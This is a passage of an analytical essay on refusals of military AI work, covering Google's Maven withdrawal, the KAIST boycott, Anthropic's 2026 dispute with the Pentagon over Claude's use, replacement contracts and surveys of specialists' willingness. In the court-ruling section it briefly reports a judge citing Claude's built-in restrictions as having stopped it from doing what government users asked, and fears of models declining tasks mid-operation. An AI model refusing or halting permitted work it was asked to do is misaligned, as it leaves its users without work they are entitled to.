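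Google was still willing to refuse a particular weapons project after it stopped promising to refuse all of them. It withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after officials had accepted its proposal. The company blamed a lack of resources, but AllMind, a financial news service, reported that Bloomberg had seen records showing that an internal ethics review came before the withdrawal.

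Google's managers also learned from the protest how to prevent another one. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company later shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder. According to Manson, several technology companies adopted a gentler method, putting government work in certain parts of the business and letting employees who objected work elsewhere. This respects individual conscience, but it also leaves military projects to the employees least likely to protest.

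### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean science and technology university, opened a center for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. In early April more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced that they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with them until its president promised that the center would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales organized the boycott and signed the letter to Google the following month. As with Google, the participants acted as individuals.

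KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, gave the promise almost immediately, and the researchers ended the boycott within days. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, called it successful in *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With Military*. The boycott did succeed in the sense that the researchers got the assurance they had demanded.

It is much less clear whether the boycott changed any research. The center had planned to work on command and decision systems, navigation for large unmanned submarines, pilot training, and object recognition and tracking. Shin's promise allowed all of this work to continue as long as a person kept control of any weapon. The object recognition and tracking work was close to what Google had been doing for Maven, which the Pentagon also defended by pointing out that humans reviewed the results. Shin said that KAIST had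 never intended to develop autonomous weapons, and he didn't announce that it would drop any projects. If he was right about its intentions, the boycott obtained a public statement of existing policy, much as the Göttingen physicists had from Adenauer.

A canceled project, a new clause in the agreement with Hanwha or a proposal KAIST turned down on these grounds would be evidence of a larger effect. The promise may have made it harder for KAIST to accept such work later, because the researchers could have resumed their boycott. But the researchers had no right to inspect the center, and the promise did not bind Hanwha, which could develop weapons with its own engineers.

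## The 2026 disputes over military AI contracts

Google left Project Maven because its employees pressured their managers to do so. In 2026 the managers of another AI company, Anthropic, themselves decided to refuse two uses of their product, but not military work in general. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The most detailed public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

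### Two limits on Claude

The military's terms for using Claude had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not see what the military asked the model to do. In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform for unclassified work, and the Pentagon asked to replace every restriction with terms allowing "all lawful purposes." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

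Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained his reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Legal experts told Nolan, for example, that the government can lawfully buy personal data from commercial brokers and have an AI system combine it, which amounts in practice to mass surveillance. A promise to obey the law is therefore a weak limit on this use.

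The Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI in either way but that suppliers had to allow every lawful purpose, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). Its officials objected to a private company setting limits on military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute made this argument in an institute statement, writing that a company may decline the government's business but can't become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

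Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. He objected that an officer under attack couldn't wait for an answer. But the Pentagon said it wasn't planning any of the uses that would have required a call, so the two sides were mostly arguing about who had the right to set limits.

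Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but added that many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

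### Two designations, two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and on March 9 the company challenged each designation in a different court.

A law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems if an adversary might sabotage them. On August 27 Lin ruled that Hegseth had used it illegally. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had applied the law to a company that didn't fit its definition of a risk. Her best evidence was that officials kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, which they would be unlikely to do if they suspected it of sabotage. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin also struck down the order to military contractors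 and blocked the government-wide ban.

On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was based on a 2018 supply chain law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. He noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He and Judge Neomi Rao found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not to retaliate for the company's views on regulating AI. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had sharply criticized Hegseth's decision at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

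The courts disagreed most about how much danger Claude posed. Katsas took seriously Hegseth's warning about AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing an operation to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin had found that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military is running it, and that the military tests each model before using it. Her findings don't fully answer the warning, because a model's training can lead it to decline a task without anyone at the company intervening. But a new contract clause would not have changed that training. The government's lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said, and Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared the company.

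On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, and by mid-November they had not decided whether to do so (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the September ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, *DefenseScoop*, October 21, 2026). Morse predicts that the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*Lawfare*, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

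These lawsuits are about the punishment, not whether the military has to use Claude. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, and even her first order against the ban, in March, let it switch to other companies.

### Who took Anthropic's place

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he shared Anthropic's "red lines". Elon Musk's company xAI also signed after Anthropic's talks collapsed, and Google did so in late April.

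| Company | When it accepted "all lawful purposes" terms | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Google, for unclassified work | Before February 27, according to press reports at the time | *Why I left Google DeepMind* |
| OpenAI | February 27 | *Why I left Google DeepMind* |
| xAI | After Anthropic's talks collapsed | Nolan |
| Google, for classified work | Late April | Nolan |
| Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon | By May 4 | Nolan |

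In the bank studies, borrowers struggled when most lenders left but had little trouble when only a few did. Anthropic was the only company to leave, and several others sold similar products. Alex Turner, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, hoped Google would refuse too, because the Pentagon would then have had fewer strong models to choose from. OpenAI's deal had already weakened that plan.

The punishment may have discouraged other companies from refusing. Anthropic told the court that the full set of bans could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. Nolan notes that Google could now argue that turning down the Pentagon's terms carried serious legal and business risks. But Google had reportedly accepted those terms for unclassified work before Anthropic's punishment, so fear of punishment can't fully explain its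 position.

### Did the military lose time or capability?

Defense officials knew that Claude would be hard to remove. In mid-February, one of them told Axios that if the Pentagon cut ties there would have to be "an orderly replacement" (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Claude was part of Palantir's Maven Smart System. Scientific American explained that technicians had to remove it from each system separately, and that any replacement needed security approval before running on a classified network. It quoted an expert who said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

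The military avoided a gap by continuing to use Claude after banning it. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) says Claude was reportedly used in the war days after Trump's order. *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* (McNamee) cites sources who told the *Washington Post* that Maven was using Claude to help identify and rank targets, and that the military would keep it until a replacement was ready. So the refusal does not seem to have interrupted the kind of targeting work that Maven's critics had feared since 2018. Anthropic had not tried to stop that work. Its two limits did not cover software that recommends targets to people, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

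On March 5 the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days, until about September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. The Marine Corps moved fastest, and by March 20 a colonel had said that it would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved, and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The BBC reported on October 5 that the military had stopped using Claude. The Korean news site iNews24, relaying the BBC story, says this was about two months late, although the dates it gives suggest little more than one.

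Replacing Claude took about seven months, somewhat longer than planned. Michael called the result "great". He said that soldiers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He is a poor judge of this because he wrote the memo that justified the designation. The comparison may also have been unfair to Claude, because the Pentagon had little reason to install new versions of a product it was removing.

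The evidence of harm is no better. Circlo, a little-known website, reported that some staff had gone back to analyzing data in Excel, that military programmers missed Anthropic's coding tool, and that Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven. These are plausible effects of a rushed switch, but Circlo doesn't show how common they were. A defense official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took him four hours on government systems. But he blamed features missing from GenAI.mil, such as AI agents and a link to his email, and adding Claude to the platform would not have supplied them.

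Claude's successor is better evidence that Anthropic was hard to replace. In April 2026 the company announced Mythos, a model it offered to selected partners for defending computer networks. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using it that month. If so, part of the department was adopting a new Anthropic model while the rest was removing the old one. Officials presumably thought no other supplier had anything as good for that job.

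The dispute mostly changed who supplied the military's AI, with some extra cost and perhaps some loss of quality during the transition. Anthropic's refusal caused only part of that cost. The Pentagon had worked under the two limits for about two years and could have continued while it brought in other suppliers. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", so the Pentagon would probably have paid to add other models eventually, though not to remove Claude in a hurry.

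### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

A refusal can also succeed if the replacement supplier gets some of the limits the first one wanted. OpenAI said its contract protected the same red lines as Anthropic's. Turner notes that some analysts disagreed and found wide loopholes in the wording. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologized for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

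By May, OpenAI's terms differed from Google's. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the military would not use its models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. Google's agreement contains no such guarantee, only wording that the technology "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't oblige the Pentagon to do anything. "Should not" expresses a preference, and a lawyer drafting an enforceable limit would write "shall not".

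The agreements also differ on the safeguards inside the models. On Bullock's reading, if a safety filter stops the government from doing something lawful, Google has to remove or adjust the filter on request. He found no similar clause in the small portion of its contract that OpenAI had published, but he warned that other clauses might undo the assurances. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, judged Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

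The backlash may have helped OpenAI get its surveillance guarantee. The company faced boycotts, a resignation and heavy press coverage, while Google signed two months later with much less public attention and got weaker terms. But Altman had said before the protest that he wanted limits like Anthropic's, so he might have asked for the guarantee anyway. OpenAI also had a stronger bargaining position in late February, when the Pentagon urgently needed a replacement for Claude, than Google did in April, after OpenAI and xAI had signed.

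Even the better terms fall short of what Anthropic asked for. Its contract had excluded both uses, whether or not they were lawful. The guarantee Bullock found covers only some kinds of surveillance, and he found no similar promise about weapons. The dispute may therefore have produced a partial limit at one company, while the standard terms for the others became weaker than those the Pentagon had accepted from Anthropic until 2026.

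Google can still turn down individual projects, as it did with the drone swarm contest. That power is less useful under a contract for a general-purpose model, because the military doesn't have to propose a separate project for each new use. According to Turner, Google accepted that it can't veto any of these uses.

### The employees' protest

When news of Google's likely classified deal leaked, close to 600 employees signed an open letter against it. By early May, a DeepMind researcher put the number of signers at about 1,000. More than 4,000 had signed the Maven letter in 2018, when Google's parent company had fewer than half as many employees as in 2026. The share who signed fell from almost 5 percent to roughly half of 1 percent. Managers kept the contract and told staff that Google "proudly" works with the military.

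Several current and former employees told Nolan that workers had lost leverage since Maven. An engineer who had resigned over that project blamed layoffs and cost-cutting, and said that companies now hope AI will replace some of their engineers. In 2018 Google feared that a bad reputation would make it hard to hire. A company that is cutting staff has less reason to worry about that, and its employees have more cause to fear for their jobs. The engineer also said that technology workers had never organized well because their employers had usually treated them generously. Google made organizing even harder when it closed internal mailing lists after Maven.

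The timing was also worse for the protesters. The Maven contract had been public for months and was due for renewal, so managers could end it by letting it expire. In 2026 employees had to stop a deal that Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating. The DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues hadn't heard of the contract or even the letter. Some of them might have signed, so the low number of signatures overstates how much opinion at Google had changed.

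Google also had much more to lose by giving in to its employees than it had over Maven. All of its main competitors except Anthropic had accepted the same terms, and the government had just shown that it would punish a company that refused. Even if Google's employees had been as secure in their jobs as they were in 2018, they might not have changed the managers' minds.

Turner instead thought that Google would ignore a hundred departing engineers but might give way to about ten, or even one, whom it could hardly replace. In the labor model, these are workers in very inelastic supply. He approached Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support the development or use of autonomous weapons. Dean signed a legal brief in support of Anthropic. Turner doubts that Dean used his influence against Google's own deal, though he can't know everything Dean said in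 private.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight procedures that Google could have offered the Pentagon. He sent it to Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and Hassabis passed it to the policy staff. Turner says nobody acted on it before Google signed the contract. He then resigned, and on July 15 he published his essay. In August Dean left Google to found a company with three colleagues. Dean says Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, tried over several meetings to keep them, which supports Turner's belief that Google values such people highly. But Dean did not publicly connect his departure with the Pentagon, and by then the contract was more than three months old. Nobody of Dean's standing is known to have threatened to leave before Google signed, so Turner's theory remains untested.

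Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, resigned in October and openly gave military work as the reason. She had started there on software for routing power through electrical grids. Biddle reports that she stopped working the day after Google announced the classified contract, using sick leave and holiday time. She objected to both the Pentagon deal and Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies cloud and AI services to Israel. In her farewell letter she urged colleagues to "stay human".

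None of these departures seems to have delayed the military's use of Gemini. Liguori wasn't working on a weapons system, and a trained general-purpose model doesn't depend on any one engineer. The resignations may have more effect on colleagues, since Turner and Liguori could publish their reasons, whereas security officers at Los Alamos forbade Joseph Rotblat to explain his. By late October, however, Google had announced no change to the contract.

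In March, a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in each of its lawsuits. They did not refuse any work themselves. Judge Lin cited their brief when she found that the government's actions discouraged experts from debating the risks of AI. The employees influenced her reasoning about free speech, but not the terms on which OpenAI and Google supplied the military.

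### What the professional bodies did

The large computing societies set general rules that leave decisions about military work to individual members. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) code of ethics, revised in 2018, requires members to avoid harm, but where a system is intended to cause harm, those responsible should make sure the harm is ethically justified. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) adopted a code closely based on it. Under either code, a programmer could build targeting software for a war they think is just, and would have grounds to decline if they thought the war unjust.

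The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) asks members to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first, but does not single out weapons. In 2016, a group of volunteers under its sponsorship recommended meaningful human control of weapons in draft guidelines on AI. Anthropic later asked for something close to this, but the draft was neither binding nor an official IEEE position, so a company negotiating with the Pentagon could hardly have cited it as a rule of the profession.

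By August the docket in Anthropic's appeal listed briefs from former military leaders, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups and technology trade associations. It listed none from ACM, AAAI, IEEE or the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), though these societies may have taken positions without filing briefs.

IASEAI had a good opportunity to speak because its members were meeting in Paris on February 25, two days before Anthropic's deadline, and one of its working groups dealt with autonomous weapons. Turner asked Stuart Russell to organize a response. Russell, a computer scientist, heads the association's steering committee and has campaigned against autonomous weapons for years. He told the closing session that leaders would probably poll the members, and he called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket". Nearly everyone in the hall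 raised a hand in favor of a statement supporting Anthropic. Turner says that Mark Nitzberg, the interim director, told him Russell would sign for the association if two-thirds of members agreed, and otherwise in his own name.

No poll followed. According to Turner, the reasons Nitzberg gave him over the next days were that the association needed more time to write a statement, that it wasn't sure which principle to cite, and that joining a heated news story had "pros and cons". Nitzberg later told him that a statement was no longer necessary because Anthropic had made its own. Turner recorded the closing session, but he says readers can't check his account of private conversations. Transformer's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit*, a shorter version of his story, makes the same complaint about Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had both signed an appeal for international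 limits on AI that gave autonomous weapons as an example but didn't publicly take Anthropic's side.

Some of Nitzberg's reasons are stronger than Turner acknowledges. Two days is very little time for a young association to consult its members, and Russell had said the poll depended on having time. But Google did not sign for another two months, so the association could have missed the deadline and still spoken before Google decided.

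A statement would probably not have stopped OpenAI, which signed two days after the Paris meeting. It might have had more effect at Google, where Turner was still trying to persuade senior managers not to sign. Yet the statement that Russell described would have defended a company's right to refuse military work without punishment, and would not have asked anyone to refuse it. When Turner asked Russell what he would say to Google and OpenAI, Russell answered that whether to take the same stand was "up to them".

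## Surveys of specialists' willingness to do military work

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI never held the poll that Russell had thought likely, but pollsters have asked other groups of specialists about military work. Unlike a pledge, which counts only people who refuse, a survey can also estimate how many qualified people the military could still hire. Surveys can therefore help estimate s, which stands for the share of experts who withdraw in the staffing formula.

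### The physicists' poll of 1986

By early 1986 thousands of academics had signed the pledge against SDI, but the signers were self-selected. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposed SDI, hired the polling firm Peter D. Hart Research Associates to find out what physicists in general thought. Physics Today reported that the firm interviewed 549 members chosen at random from the American Physical Society's directory, each by telephone for about 25 minutes. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

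| Question | Against SDI | For SDI |
|---|---|---|
| Is SDI a step in the wrong direction or the right one? | 54% | 29% |
| Should the United States deploy SDI systems? | 62% | 23% |
| Should it test them? | 49% | 43% |
| Should it do basic laboratory research on SDI? | 21% | 77% |

Physicists opposed SDI by nearly two to one, with 54 percent considering it a wrong step, yet 77 percent favored the kind of laboratory research that SDI was offering to pay universities for. Since those figures add up to 131 percent, at least 31 percent of the sample held both views and could take an SDI grant without hypocrisy.

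The published results do not show how many physicists would have refused the money. The closest estimate is the 21 percent who opposed laboratory research, but some of them may have needed a grant, and some who favored the research may have wanted a civilian agency to fund it. More than half the faculty in the leading physics departments signed the pledge, but they were not typical of the society's members, many of whom worked in industry or government laboratories and had little say over who funded them.

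The poll also found that more physicists approved than disapproved of the Trident submarine, the cruise missile and the Stealth bomber, which gives little support to the idea that they rejected military work as such. Their doubts about SDI were partly technical. They agreed, by 83 to 11 percent, that the Soviet Union could find ways around a defense that worked against its current weapons. The share of physicists who refused to work on SDI would therefore have been a poor guide to how many would refuse to work on a new submarine.

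The Union of Concerned Scientists had a stake in the result, but it had no reason to want the finding on laboratory research. The random sample also makes the poll much more useful than one conducted that spring by William Shurcliff, a retired Harvard physicist. Shurcliff wrote to all 1,505 American residents in the directory of the National Academy of Sciences. He began by telling them that SDI was "doomed to failure" and that he planned to use their answers to persuade Congress to curtail it. Of the 530 who replied, 461 opposed SDI and 20 supported it. Opponents made up 87 percent of those who replied but only 31 percent of those he wrote to, and the views of the 975 who did not reply are unknown.

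### What AI specialists would work on

After the Maven protest, many journalists described a rift between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, checked this with a survey in the spring of 2020, reported in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020). They emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at companies in six American cities and got 160 replies, a response rate of 4 percent. Of the 140 who said how they generally felt about working on an AI project with Defense Department funding, 38 percent were positive, nearly 40 percent neutral and less than a quarter negative.

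Respondents' willingness depended heavily on the task. Each read about one hypothetical contract that their employer might bid for. Of those who read about predicting extreme weather to help American disaster relief, 86 percent were willing to work on the project, compared with 42 percent of those who read about augmented reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle. The groups were very small. The 42 percent represents 8 of 19 people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 23 and 64 percent. Even so, the difference between humanitarian and battlefield projects was too large to attribute to chance.

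In a 2019 survey, 524 researchers who had published at the leading AI conferences overwhelmingly opposed researchers' working on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. They were less opposed to work on other military uses, particularly logistics. The survey measured what they thought their profession should do, which may differ from what each of them would do if offered the job.

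The research organization RAND then surveyed software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021. According to CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, 71 percent of the 1,178 respondents were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force without supervision. Many were also concerned about AI that recommended lethal force but left the decision to a person, which is closer to what Maven does. They were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with a group of protective and non-battlefield uses, including auditing payments, managing supply chains and shooting down unmanned weapons. RAND asked whether people were comfortable with the military using AI in these ways, not whether they would build it, so the 71 percent isn't the share who would refuse the work either.

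Specialists' willingness to do surveillance work is harder to rank against their willingness to work on logistics or lethal weapons, because the published results give no comparable percentage for it. Some respondents to Aiken and colleagues' survey, however, named mass surveillance when asked for the best reason to turn down Pentagon work.

Because the task matters so much to specialists, a sponsor can recruit some reluctant ones by offering them different work. Among respondents with a negative view of Pentagon projects, 45 percent said that administrative or non-combat work would make them more willing. A contractor could, for example, assign objectors to logistics software and give the targeting work to others. Only 9 percent of this group said a greater threat from foreign adversaries would make them more willing, compared with 40 percent of those who already had a positive view. Warnings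 about foreign enemies would mostly have encouraged people who were already willing.

### Employer and country

People who had worked for an employer with Pentagon contracts were more positive about such projects, especially if they had worked on one directly. Experience may have reassured them, or people with objections may have avoided those employers. Some respondents said that concerns about the Defense Department had affected where they chose to work. The survey found no significant difference between the East and West Coasts or between large and small companies.

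RAND compared employers more directly by surveying engineers at large software companies and defense contractors, as well as graduates of leading computer science programs. ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* reports that at least a third of the engineers at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI, and that almost 20 percent of engineers in the defense industry had served in the armed forces, compared with fewer than 2 percent in Silicon Valley. If engineers at a software company refuse a project, a defense contractor can therefore offer it to engineers who are more likely to have served.

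The surveys provide less evidence on whether willingness varies by nationality. CSET sampled only people working in the United States, and 81 percent of those who gave their citizenship were American. The Japanese grant figures suggest that willingness can differ between countries and change quickly within one, but they count applications from institutions, not opinions. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey that Ipsos carried out in January 2026 of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan, Finland and the United States. It compared support for military uses of AI that left people with different degrees of control. It sampled the general public, so it can't show whether Chinese or Finnish engineers would accept military work, but the same questions would suit an international survey of specialists.

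### Newer surveys

The CSET and RAND surveys predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the release of ChatGPT and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Specialists may since have become more willing to do military work because war seems closer, or less willing because AI can do more, so neither survey measures opinion in 2026.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London ran a much larger survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). More than 4,000 AI researchers responded, which the team believes makes it the largest survey of the profession. The team did its fieldwork in the summer of 2024, according to an earlier report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), so even these answers predate the 2026 contracts. The survey covered researchers' values, their hopes for the future of AI and the role of the public. It included the open question "What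 worries you most about AI?", which Karanam discusses in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The answers to that question can't show what share of researchers would refuse military work, because a researcher might worry most about autonomous weapons and still accept a Pentagon grant for work on translation.

Two more recent polls, both from 2026, surveyed different groups. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (September 2026) found that 96 percent of the national security practitioners surveyed agreed that humans and not AI should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Most of them have no objection to military work, so their answers show that someone can support strict limits on a weapon without refusing to help the armed forces. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that nearly half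 of 1,541 registered American voters sided with Anthropic over Hegseth in March. Voters' opinions could affect a project's legitimacy, but they would hardly affect its staffing.

### From a survey answer to a staffing estimate

The staffing formula includes the share of experts who would refuse military work at any salary. In CSET's 2020 survey of AI professionals, only 7 percent, or about ten people, felt extremely negative about working on Defense Department projects. Despite the small number, this is probably the best available measure of firm refusal. Those who felt somewhat negative might accept the work for a higher salary, and the formula accounts for them through e, the elasticity of supply.

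The table shows the formula's results for s = 0.07 and for a deliberately high figure of 58 percent, the share who did not say they were willing to work on the battlefield headset. It uses the same illustrative elasticities as before, with the elasticity of demand, d, fixed at 0.5.

| Share who withdraw (s) | Supply elasticity (e) | Staffing | Pay | Total payroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4 | −0.8% | +1.6% | +0.8% |
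| 7% | 0.5 | −3.6% | +7.5% | +4% |
| 58% | 4 | −9% | +21% | +10% |
| 58% | 0.5 | −35% | +138% | +54% |

If 7 percent refuse, a project with 500 AI staff would end up 4 people short when replacements are easy to find and 18 short when they are scarce. Few managers would notice losing 4 people, but losing 18 would be inconvenient. A refusal rate of 58 percent would cripple a project that needed rare skills, but that figure surely overstates firm refusal because it includes anyone who was merely unenthusiastic. Even 7 percent probably overstates the effect of a new public refusal, since many people who feel that strongly already avoid military work.

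The survey also can't show which value of e is right. It listed nine things that might make respondents more willing, from basic research to stronger privacy commitments, but not higher pay. A better survey would record who still refused as the salary offered increased.

If the 160 people who replied were typical of the roughly 4,000 whom CSET contacted, about 1,700 of them would have been willing to work on the headset. That would be more than enough people for most software projects, and CSET had contacted only a sample of the country's AI workforce.

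### Silent majorities and empty threats

About 96 percent of the people CSET contacted did not reply, so it is hard to know whether the 160 who did were typical. RAND's response rate was even lower, at 1.1 percent. Leaving national defense out of some invitations made no clear difference to CSET's response rate, so the subject may not have put many people off. CSET's respondents also resembled the wider group in where they worked and what they did, but people with the same job in the same city can disagree about the Pentagon. RAND told the people it invited that the Pentagon's AI center was paying for the survey, which may have led some opponents to ignore the invitation and others to reply so they could complain.

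People may also not do what they tell pollsters they would. In the CSET experiment, 20 percent of respondents said they would avoid the project if their employer bid for it, but very few said they would resign, threaten to resign or protest in public. Avoiding a project is much easier than quitting, and a large company can usually assign someone else. The small number willing to resign at least fits what has happened at Google, where thousands signed the Maven letter and about a dozen people left. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the BBC spoke to several workers who had left Google DeepMind or might soon do so.

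Some specialists would not know they were doing military work, so they could not refuse it. Only 17 percent of CSET's respondents always knew who was funding their projects. The problem is even greater with general-purpose AI models, because an engineer who improves a model for office workers also improves it for the Pentagon.

### When a few people matter most

Surveys count every respondent equally, but some researchers contribute more to a project than others. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, the best five produce 40 percent of its output, and seven people leave. If all seven come from the other 95, the laboratory loses about 4 percent of its output. If two of the seven are among the best five, it loses about 19 percent. The refusal share in a survey would be 7 percent in both cases.

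The physicists' poll suggests that the second case may be more realistic. Opposition to SDI was strongest among members who said they knew the most about it, and the pledge drew many signatures in the leading departments. The physicists with the most to offer the program may therefore have been the least willing to join it. The AI surveys are too small to test this, because a sample of 160 probably would not include even one person of the rank that Cukor failed to recruit for Maven.

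Eminent researchers who object will not necessarily withhold their work. Jeff Dean backed Anthropic in court (Nolan 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*), but he stayed at Google when it signed its own classified contract. If a project depends on a handful of such people, asking each of them what they would do would be more informative than surveying thousands of their colleagues.
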